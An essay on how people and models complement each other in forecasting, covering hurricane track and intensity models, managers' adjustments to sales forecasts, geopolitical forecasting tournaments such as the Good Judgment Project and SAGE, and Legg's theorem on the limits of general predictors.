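Forecasters need to know which aspects of a storm each model predicts well. The European Centre's learned model beat its physics model on hurricane tracks in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who knew this could use the model's track forecast and ignore its wind speeds. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for AI models' persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength. Lowry reports that it cut the model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction does not yet work for the ensemble version, which forecasters find more useful.

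The corrected consensus, however, chooses among models automatically, and in Franklin's figures for 2026 it was the best source on intensity, ahead of the DeepMind model and the official forecast. Hogsett calls physics-based and AI models highly complementary because they make different kinds of errors. If that is right, a program may gain as much from combining them as a person would.

A model can also fail in a way that its past record does not predict. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the GFS repeatedly predicted that the storm would turn out to sea, but it did not. The model's five-day track forecasts were off by more than 500 miles on average, Gizmodo reported. The GFS is the Weather Service's main global model, so the forecasters had to set aside their own agency's simulation. Slides from NOAA, the agency's parent body, show that four days before landfall the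 forecasters predicted the storm would be over western Jamaica, only 11 nautical miles from where it went. But the DeepMind model did as well or slightly better on Melissa, so a forecaster who followed it would also have avoided the GFS's mistake.

Novak and colleagues mention a similar task in everyday forecasting, in which forecasters exclude a model from the average if it has produced a tropical cyclone where none is likely. They also cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart's concern that forecasters may get worse at spotting such cases as automation takes over more of their work.

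Forecasters deliberately accept some error in the official track to keep it steady. A model's predicted landfall can swing back and forth every few hours, and a county can't order an evacuation at noon and cancel it at six. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are sure that a shift is real. Lowry's example is Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. The DeepMind model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but at first its track shifted far more between forecasts. From 2023 to 2025, the centre's Atlantic forecasts were steadier than those of the main models and consensus programs, and similarly or more accurate. A program could also smooth its forecasts, but someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

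Forecasters also use judgement to estimate the probability, in steps of 10%, that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues checked 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day outlook, disturbances given a 10% to 30% chance developed more often than forecast.

The centre issues warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds or a storm surge are expected to reach the coast. Asked whether AI will replace hurricane forecasters, Hogsett answers with a "resounding no". His reasons are mostly about warning people, who need a coherent message from someone they trust. For example, the centre's best-known graphic, a cone around the predicted track, needs explaining. Staff draw it so that two-thirds of the official forecast errors of the past five years would fall inside, so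 the storm's centre can be expected to stray outside about a third of the time. The cone also doesn't show how far the wind and flooding will reach. For 2026 the centre added inland watches and warnings to the graphic and began testing a version that covers a wider range of possible tracks, according to NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season*.

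## Sales forecasts that managers adjust

Companies forecast sales much as the National Hurricane Center forecasts storms. Software produces a first figure, and people decide the final one. But a company may need new figures for hundreds or thousands of products every month, and few people check them against what happened. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer where four people handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week.

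The software often uses some form of exponential smoothing, a method from the 1950s that forecasts next month's sales as a weighted average of past sales, with the latest months counting most. Staff from sales, marketing, production and logistics then meet to review the forecasts and change those they disagree with. They may know that a supermarket plans to promote a product, that a large customer has gone to a competitor, or that a strike will close a depot. Forecasters call such a change a judgemental adjustment. This takes a lot of time. A pharmaceutical company that Fildes and Goodwin studied held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 working hours.

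These managers can know things that the software doesn't. If people and models complement each other anywhere, they should do so here.

### Averaging a model and a manager

*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings, and then combined the two. In all five, the combination was more accurate than either the model or the managers alone, so it passes the strict test of complementarity.

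The measure of accuracy was R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. On average, the combination's R² was 0.09 higher than that of the better single source, a gain of 16%. These figures imply that the better source explained a little over half of the variation and the combination about 65%.

R², as regression usually calculates it, measures whether forecasts rise and fall with sales, not whether they are at the right level, so overestimating every product by a fifth doesn't lower a manager's R². The paper's subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager", recommends a simple average as a rule of thumb, but the 16% gain is for combinations in general, and the simple average may have gained less.

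*Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* splits an expert's forecast into a part that could be reproduced by a formula, like the ones that imitated Dawes's students, and a remainder that comes from intuition. The remainder contains any private information the expert has, along with the expert's whims, and averaging the forecast with a model's halves the effect of both.

Most companies show the software's forecast to their staff and let them overwrite it, rather than averaging the two. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software forecasts sales of 600 units, a manager raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The manager's change increases the error from 20 units (3.4% of sales) to 70 units (12.1%). The table adds three other possible outcomes and a third forecast halfway between the software's and the manager's.

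| Actual sales | Error of baseline (600) | Error of manager's figure (650) | Error of average (625) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| 610 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 640 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| 700 | 100 | 50 | 75 |

The manager's change improves the forecast only if sales end up above 625. If sales are 610, the manager was right to expect more than the software did but still made the forecast worse. Averaging the two forecasts reduces both the harm from a bad adjustment and the benefit from a good one.

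### Which adjustments helped

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the actual sales from four companies. Three were manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products), and the fourth was a retailer with four forecasters. On average, adjustments made the manufacturers' forecasts more accurate and the retailer's less accurate.

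*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed only about a tenth. The retailer supplied most of the 60,000 forecasts, so the evidence on adjustments comes from roughly 12,500 of them. The table shows the manufacturers' results. Percentage error is the gap between forecast and actual sales, divided by actual sales.

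| Manufacturers | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before the change | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Smaller changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Larger changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |

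On average, downward changes improved accuracy a great deal and upward changes reduced it. Part of this contrast comes from how error is measured. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be off by any amount, so a few large overestimates can raise the average error a lot. Median accuracy, which such extremes hardly affect, improved slightly even for upward changes, but it improved more for downward ones. Downward changes were also more often in the right direction, a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the errors.

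Fildes and Goodwin report that adjustments reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward changes would have raised the reduction to over 20 points. The second figure seems too high because it is the average for the downward changes alone, whereas 3.6 is the average for all changed forecasts. Averaged over all of them, the reduction under a ban would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what the managers achieved.

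Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism. Sales and marketing staff believe in their promotions, and forecasters tend to share their enthusiasm. Another reason may be that bad news is often more precise. When a customer leaves, the company can look up how much that customer used to buy, but it has to guess how many people a promotion will attract.

Large changes did better than small ones, probably because staff tend to make them only when they have reliable information, knowing that senior managers will ask questions if a big change goes wrong. Small upward changes were in the right direction only slightly more than half the time. Small changes are often hedges based on doubtful information, or just tinkering. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and let later ones through as they tire.

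At the manufacturers, a third of the changes that followed a change in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction. Such repeats should have been rare if the managers were right about events and wrong only about timing, for instance if a promotion took effect a month late.

At the retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Its forecasters were estimating how much stock to hold rather than how much would sell. For example, they might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because 550 units would cover all but exceptional demand. That is a reasonable way to decide how much to order, but they called the result a forecast, and a colleague could easily mistake it for expected sales. They had also never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable.

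The retailer's software was poor too. Assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's gave smaller average errors than either the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones. Some of the benefit of the retailer's downward changes therefore probably came from correcting errors that a better program would have avoided, as happened with rain forecasts.

A larger study was even less favourable to managers. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, though large downward adjustments again worked well. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information that the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This is a bigger problem for complementarity than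 optimism is, because a company can correct consistent optimism with a formula, as the study confirmed, but a formula can't supply information that managers didn't use.

### Better baselines

The software has meanwhile improved. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s. Entrants forecast the same data series, and the organisers score them against later values they have held back. In the early competitions, simple methods such as exponential smoothing beat sophisticated ones, which tended to fit random variation in the past data as if it were a lasting pattern.

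Slawek Smyl of Uber won the fourth contest, M4, in 2018 with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Makridakis and colleagues tested the runner-up's method on data from the first contest, and it beat that contest's best method, so the gain comes from better methods, not easier data. On one of the three measures, though, a plain average of two standard methods did almost as well.

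Machine learning won M5, the Walmart contest, in 2020. The data covered promotions as well as sales, so a model could learn some of what a store manager would once have added by hand. Fildes points out in *Superforecasters of Tomorrow* that most machine-learning methods still failed to beat the important statistical benchmarks. The results were similar in VN1, a 2024 contest to forecast 13 weeks of online sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. Boosted trees did well again, but according to Foresight (2025), a journal for business forecasters, surprisingly few of the more than 250 entrants beat a forecast of no change.

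A company can use a time-series foundation model without fitting it to its own sales data, and the best of these models now at least rival carefully tuned ones. But they are reportedly weak on irregular series, which is a serious drawback for a shop with many slow-selling products.

Many companies do not use modern forecasting methods. Paul Goodwin, who worked on the adjustment studies, writes in Foresight that spreadsheets still appear to be the most common forecasting software. He adds that office politics often turns the forecast into a statement of what the company hopes to sell. A manager's corrections may therefore still improve an old-fashioned baseline, even if the same corrections would add nothing to a modern one.

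### A field experiment with a modern baseline

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested how much human involvement helps when machine learning produces the baseline forecast. They worked with a multinational consumer goods maker that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The software combined a neural network with a standard statistical method. Its inputs included scheduled promotions and the retailer's own demand signals, which managers elsewhere often add by hand.

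The forecasting process had six steps. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. The software worked alone on 873 products. Experienced forecasters could intervene at two steps for another 746, when the software estimated the retailer's share of demand in each region and when it weighed the supplier's forecast against the retailer's. The forecasters took part in all six steps for the remaining 269. Products launched less than six months earlier counted as new. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

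| | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |

For established products, full human involvement halved the error at 13 weeks. At two weeks, limited involvement worked best and full involvement brought no improvement. For new products, full involvement roughly doubled the error, while limited involvement made no statistically significant difference.

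This contradicts the common view that people are most useful when data is scarce. Revilla and colleagues argue that the software could make up for a new product's short sales record by using patterns from the whole product range, whereas people with only a few weeks of sales to look at mistook chance movements for trends. With an established product, an experienced forecaster knows what normal sales look like and can recognise an exception.

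The results deserve some caution because they cover only the last week of the experiment, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting trade. If new products made up the same share of each group, the forecasters were fully involved with only about 70 new products. Oddly, the software alone also did worse on established products than on new ones at 13 weeks, which suggests that people were again partly correcting a weak baseline. Still, the experiment used real products, random assignment and forecasters who didn't know what was being tested, a combination found in few other studies of adjustment.

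### What managers still know

A language model can read a promotion plan or a customer's email, so it might take over some of the work that once required a manager. In 2023, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru compared language models with human experts at forecasting retail sales in ordinary and promotional periods. The language models were not consistently more accurate, according to a summary by Fildes and colleagues. Those models are now several generations old, and by 2026 language-model forecasters had roughly matched the best people on general questions. That result may not carry over to sales, because language models have added little on purely numerical series. A company might do best to have a language model read the documents and a numerical model forecast from the sales record.

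Fildes doubts that any general method, language models included, will ever be the most accurate everywhere, because every forecasting problem has its own peculiarities. He may be right, but a general method can still be useful to a company if it beats the company's present software and the people who adjust its forecasts. The studies of adjustment suggest that this is often not very hard.

Some private knowledge will remain out of a language model's reach. In the Chinese experiment, forecasters could ask colleagues about a new display, new production equipment, or another big customer with first claim on the stock. Somebody has usually written such things down, so a language model with access to the company's files could find many of them. It could not find what exists only in someone's head, such as a salesperson's impression after a phone call that a buyer is about to leave. Knowledge like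 that can be a broken leg and justify a large change to the forecast.

Companies seldom know whose impressions deserve this trust. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed forecasters and found that 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. A sales planner may never learn whether last spring's changes helped, whereas hurricane forecasters see their errors after every storm. Feedback alone may not be enough. In a laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and losing them money.

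Managers also have to decide what to do with an accurate forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of bakeries in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered sales. One possible reason is that the shops baked less and ran out more often. How many extra loaves a shop should bake to avoid running out depends on the profit per loaf and on whether disappointed customers come back. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to forecast the most likely demand first, and only then adjust the figure for the costs of having too much or too little.

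## Geopolitical questions and the attempts to build a hybrid

Forecasters have few coups, resignations or treaty withdrawals to learn from in any one country, and no two are much alike. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls world politics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because its data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past cases a new one should be compared with. This is where people should be most likely to have an advantage over models. Nearly all the evidence in this section dates from 1984 to 2019, when people competed only with statistical models. Language models have since roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on such questions.

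In an early large test of human forecasting, Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions between 1984 and 2003 from 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts, as he recounts in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. A typical question was whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same, according to an essay by Dan Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The experts were also overconfident. When they were 85% sure, they were right about 65% to 70% of the time, as Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* (2019) reports from a talk by Tetlock.

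The more accurate experts differed from the rest in how they thought, not in their qualifications or access to secrets. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who explained everything with one big idea, and "foxes" for those who drew on many sources and often changed their minds. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. Even the foxes only sometimes beat the extrapolation rules, and formal statistical models beat all the experts.

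Many of Tetlock's questions were less general than they sound, which weakens this result as evidence against the idea that people are better at general questions. The formal models predicted a quantity from its past values and those of related quantities, such as inflation from past inflation and unemployment. Such models need a series of numbers, so their success shows little about one-off events. For those events, "more of the same" means predicting that nothing will change by the deadline, which is usually right. The experts had also worked alone, and nobody had trained them or selected them for accuracy.

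### How the superforecasters were found

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament to find out how much better people could forecast. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on about 500 questions. Most concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers picked questions whose sensible probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin.

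*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the project's experiments on its own volunteers. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught them to start from base rates, to average estimates from existing models, polls and experts, and to beware of overconfidence. The human forecasters could therefore already have been using statistical models when they found them.

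After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental groups. These 60 people, about the top 2%, became the first superforecasters and worked in five elite teams of 12. In the second year, their scores showed no sign of the slip back towards the average that would be expected if they had merely been lucky.

The table shows second-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what they would be under the scoring used so far, and always answering 50% scores 0.50.

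| Average Brier score, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%. Working in a team cut error by 18%, and training and teamwork together cut it by 28%. The superforecasters' error was about half that of untrained people working alone, and they were as accurate in the first week as those people were in the last.

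Part of the superforecasters' lead came from effort. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in the ordinary teams, so they kept up with the news far better. The experiment also can't separate their talent from the benefit of working with other talented people, since none of the 60 stayed in an ordinary team for comparison.

Software then combined the individual forecasts. It gave more weight to people with better records and to recent forecasts, and it pushed the average away from 50%. That last step makes sense because if several people each say 70% based on different pieces of evidence, someone who knew all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. One way to make the adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 70 to 30 into 4,900 to 900, or about 84%. Mellers and colleagues give no separate figure for what the software added, so its contribution can't be compared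 with those of training and teams.

Even a well-run crowd could be badly wrong. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved Yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The teams had probably followed the base rate more closely, which is still the right policy over many questions.

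### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The winning method already combined people and software, but the software only averaged the human forecasts. In 2017 IARPA launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether machines could usefully supply forecasts of their own. The reasoning was the familiar argument that people and machines have complementary strengths. In Tetlock and Paul Schoemaker's version, combining them works best when the situation is new but there is plenty of data, or when it is familiar but there is little data.

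IARPA chose three contractors, including the University of Southern California, whose researchers built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes SAGE's second season, which ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions on politics, economics, disease and science.

Only 177 of these questions, or 44%, came with a usable data series. One asked for the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. SAGE's software matched the wording of the question to a data source, drew a chart of past prices and fitted an ARIMA model, a standard method that forecasts a series from its recent values and the model's recent errors. It then turned the forecast into a probability for each possible answer. For example, if the forecast is 110 shillings with a standard deviation of 5, and errors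 follow a bell curve, the price has about a 68% chance of falling between 105 and 115, a 16% chance of being lower and a 16% chance of being higher.

The other 221 questions had no such chart. The team built special models for some elections and leaders' resignations, and tried to answer other questions from the outcomes of similar earlier questions or from databases of political events. These models covered very few questions or were inaccurate.

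SAGE's 547 participants, recruited through the online job site Amazon Mechanical Turk, received $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the chart, the chart with the ARIMA forecast, or an interactive version in which they could change the model. The control group, another 538 people from the same pool, used a different website and saw neither charts nor model forecasts.

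SAGE pooled the forecasts by keeping the most recent 40% for each question and giving more weight to people who had been accurate, who updated in small steps or who wrote fuller explanations. It then added the machine forecast as if it came from several extra people. In the best version, a model with a data series counted as eight forecasters of average skill, and any other model as four. A model with a data series would therefore have half the weight if eight average people had answered, and a tenth if 72 had.

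The best SAGE entry scored 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best entry based on the control group, an improvement of about 10%. Benjamin and colleagues present this as a success for the hybrid, but in their own breakdown the machine forecasts account for only 3% of the improvement. The winning entry combined forecasts from the control group and SAGE's participants, so it drew on about twice as many people. Applying SAGE's averaging method to the control group alone would have produced 31% of the improvement, and adding SAGE's participants brought this to 97%.

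The models may have helped indirectly, because about two-thirds of SAGE's participants could see them. On questions where the team's strongest model was available, pooled forecasts from people who had seen a model were 6% more accurate than those from people who had not. Adding the model's forecast to the pool improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

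Machine forecasts helped more when there were few human forecasters. When the researchers removed forecasters at random, accuracy fell less if the pool included a model. An agency with thousands of questions and a few hundred forecasters might value that resilience more than a slightly better score on each question. In a simulation, dropping the worst human forecasters and capping the number of forecasts on popular questions also improved the score, from 0.397 to 0.375, while using only 38% of the forecasts.

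### Where the models did better

The 2019 results show no consistent differences by topic, region or length of question. The system was most accurate on yes-or-no questions and least accurate on questions with several unordered answers. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) breaks down the scores from the first season, in 2018, by data source. Beger and Ward built SAGE's forecasting module and found its overall performance disappointing. On all the questions each group answered, it averaged 0.39, against 0.43 for the paid participants and 0.32 for unpaid volunteers. The table shows a selection of sources and uses only questions that had a machine forecast.

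| Average Brier score, 2018 | Questions | Machine | Paid participants | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killings by Boko Haram | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Protest and violence data, five answers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Protest and violence data, two answers | 7 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| OECD economic figures | 7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Food prices | 3 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

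The machine did best on counts of killings, violent events and hacks. To see the trend in these counts, a person would have to download a long list of incidents and add them up by month, which few participants would do for one question out of dozens. So some of the machine's advantage came from simply having the figures. People did better on food prices, where they could follow the news during the month while the model had no new data until the next official figure. Each row has only two to seven questions, though, so chance could explain much of this.

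The 2019 models were better. On 153 questions with forecasts from every method being compared, a simple average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing beat the average person and came close to the best pooled human forecast. Across questions, its scores correlated only weakly with the crowd's (0.3). These conditions should be close to ideal for a hybrid. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a rule in which a second person decides when a person and a machine disagree. They show mathematically that this combination has the best chance of beating both people and machine when the two are about equally accurate and their decisions aren't too closely related.

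SAGE gained so little partly because its models made a few very bad forecasts, mostly due to bad data. For example, the oil exporters' group OPEC published its production figures in monthly PDFs that software could not easily read, so in 2018 SAGE used a substitute source for Iraqi oil production. Both the resulting chart and the forecast pointed to the wrong answer. A hybrid can still work despite such errors if it can identify which of its forecasts to rely on for a given question. Late in the 2019 season, the researchers trained a program to predict when the model would beat the crowd. Given one question where the model beat the crowd and one where it didn't, the program would have correctly identified which was which about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

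Under the competition's rules, the teams could not tune a model by hand for a particular question, and they sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the question opened. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that they should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. Their results are a fair test of automatic forecasting across a wide range of subjects, but they do not show how well the best possible model for each subject would have performed.

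### How people used the machine forecast

In one experiment, volunteers who saw a machine forecast mostly ignored it. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared volunteers who saw only a chart with others who also saw an ARIMA forecast, and estimated how far the forecast moved the second group from what they would otherwise have believed. On average, people gave 86% of the weight to their own view and 14% to the model. Someone who would have said 60%, and saw a model forecast of 30%, would end up at about 56%.

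The more accurate half of the volunteers gave the model a weight of about 15%, against 7% for the rest. They were also better at giving it more weight on questions where it was beating most people. Both groups trusted the model more when it supported what they already thought, and this bias was nearly twice as strong in the less accurate half.

Such stubbornness was fairly sensible here because the model was no better than the people, though psychologists often describe it as irrational distrust of algorithms. Abeliuk and colleagues calculated that trusting the model more on every question would have helped where the model was good and hurt where it was poor, with the harm somewhat larger. Knowing which questions the model was good at would have helped. The study also can't show whether people distrusted the model or were just confident in themselves.

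Beger and Ward found that in 2018, volunteers who saw only a chart forecast slightly better than those who saw nothing extra, while those who saw both a chart and a model did slightly worse. On questions with a machine forecast, the chart-only group scored 0.23, the group with nothing extra 0.28, and the group with both 0.32 (lower is better). The groups ranked in the same order on questions that had no chart or model to show, so they evidently differed in some other way.

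In 2019 the best forecasters again benefited, doing better with the ARIMA forecast than the best in the control group did without it, while the typical participant did slightly worse than the typical member of the control group. Letting people adjust the model brought no clear benefit, and they rarely used the controls. A half-hour cartoon course on probability and on when to trust a model did improve accuracy. As with sales managers, only a minority could add something to a model, and a system that treats everyone alike will waste much of what that minority knows.

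### A model with one job

ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, has a much narrower task than SAGE, whose software had to handle any question IARPA published. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo use ViEWS to forecast how many people will die in armed conflict in each country each month, up to three years ahead. Its models learn from past conflict deaths and from country characteristics such as population, economy and political institutions.

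Conflict deaths suit a statistical model because the same question can be asked about every country every month. Thirty years of records for 190 countries contain about 68,000 country-months, most with no deaths. A forecast of no deaths next month in a peaceful country is almost always right, and a country at war last month will probably still be at war. Outbreaks are the difficult cases, and the records contain far fewer examples of them for a model to learn from.

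An aid agency can use such forecasts every month to decide where to hold supplies. But ViEWS can't predict whether two governments will sign a ceasefire, who will win an election or whether a minister will resign. It would also have been little use for the China Sea question, because a fisherman with a piece of glass does not count as a party to an armed conflict. It may not even fit a question about conflict deaths. For example, one of the 2018 questions asked how many killings by Boko Haram the Council on Foreign Relations would report for June. A forecast for all of Nigeria includes other armed groups and uses a different count, so somebody would have to work out how the two figures relate.

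A person does that sort of translation without much thought. One question in the earlier tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. A forecaster had to see that a resignation and a lost confidence vote would both count, and then look for evidence about each. Someone had to build a table of past governments before a statistical model could be used on the question, and the next question, perhaps about a naval clash, needed a different table.

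SAGE had only a limited ability to read questions. In 2018 its software could make a forecast only if a question's wording matched a template written in advance. Researchers were already trying to extract answers about future events from news articles, but someone first had to select suitable articles. By 2019 SAGE included a language model, Google's BERT, which could recognise that two questions were about similar things, and the team used it to recommend questions to human forecasters. Only later language models could answer the questions. Harford reports that by October 2026 the best systems built on these models scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, a tenth of a point below the typical superforecaster.

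## Is general forecasting as hard as general intelligence?

To answer every question in IARPA's competition, SAGE's software would have had to understand each one, work out which facts mattered, find them and reason about them. People use the same abilities for nearly all intellectual work, so perhaps a machine that could forecast on any subject could do most of that work too.

The strongest claim is that general forecasting is AI-complete, meaning as hard as building a machine with the full range of human ability. The term is modelled on "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for a family of hard problems. Each of these problems can be restated as any other, so a fast method for one would give fast methods for all. To prove that forecasting is AI-complete, one would have to show that every other intellectual task can be restated as a forecast.

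### The argument

A general forecasting question can be about anything, and even a simple one may draw on several fields. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it is that Americans will have half as many colds by 2040, and it answered 7%. Its reasons concerned virology (more than 200 viruses cause colds), the length of drug trials, the budget of a new project to end colds, people's reluctance to use a nasal spray every day against a mild illness, and the lack of good statistics on colds. A virologist might have missed half of these. Forecasters also can't prepare by studying one field, because the next question may be about something unrelated, such as an election in Ethiopia.

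The argument's other step is that any problem with a checkable answer can be turned into a forecasting question. Suppose someone will multiply two 20-digit numbers on a computer tomorrow, and the question is whether the tenth digit of the result will be a 7. A forecaster who can't multiply such numbers should say 10%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.09, while one who does the multiplication scores 0. Similarly, the problem of finding an engine fault can be posed as a question about what a mechanic will find.

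This works even for problems that nobody has solved. A question might ask whether a mathematical conjecture will turn out to be true, and be cancelled if the conjecture is still open in 2030. Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a proof, can settle such questions. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of earlier predictions about AI, reports that AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, and that proof checkers verified them. A forecaster who knows nothing about a conjecture can say 50%, but doing reliably better requires working through some of the mathematics.

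A forecaster who was always certain and always right about such questions could therefore solve every checkable problem. But a forecaster can do well without being perfect, as the person who said 10% did by scoring 0.09 without multiplying anything.

The word "checkable" also excludes much of what people do, such as explaining an idea clearly or comforting a friend, because these tasks have no agreed answer to check. *Hurtling through 2026* includes a prediction about whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. The reviewer had to call the result ambiguous because people doubted that the agents could explain their proofs well enough.

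### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a very general predictor can't be simple. In his proof, a predictor is a program that reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each digit from the ones before it. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

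For any predictor, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s that it always gets wrong, by making each digit the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier ones. For example, one simple predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if they are level. It starts by guessing 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. The digits are now level, so it guesses 0 again and the third digit is 1. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence runs 101010 and so on, which a child could continue.

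The program that writes the opposite sequence is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn its opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*. Since the predictor is at most slightly simpler than the sequence, its complexity must be at least about *n*. Legg also showed that a complexity of about *n* is enough, by describing a predictor that runs all the programs of length up to *n* and copies one whose output has matched so far.

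Guessing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the builder of the sequence can always choose the digit that the predictor considers less likely, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss. Legg also proved that beyond a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is this powerful. He concluded that developing very general predictors would at some point have to become mainly experimental. Language models fit that description, since they are enormous and developers improve them largely by trial and error.

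However, the theorem concerns the worst case. The opposite sequence is designed to defeat one particular predictor, and elections and harvests are not. Legg also showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose digits don't take an extremely long time to compute, provided that the predictor has unlimited time. A version of the theorem still applies to real forecasters, whose time is limited, but again only in the worst case.

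The theorem also applies to people. If a program could in principle imitate someone's guesses, the same recipe would produce a sequence that this person always gets wrong, so the theorem gives no reason to think that people can predict things that machines can't. Complexity is also different from intelligence, since a program that contains a huge table of random digits is complex but useless.

### What tournament questions require

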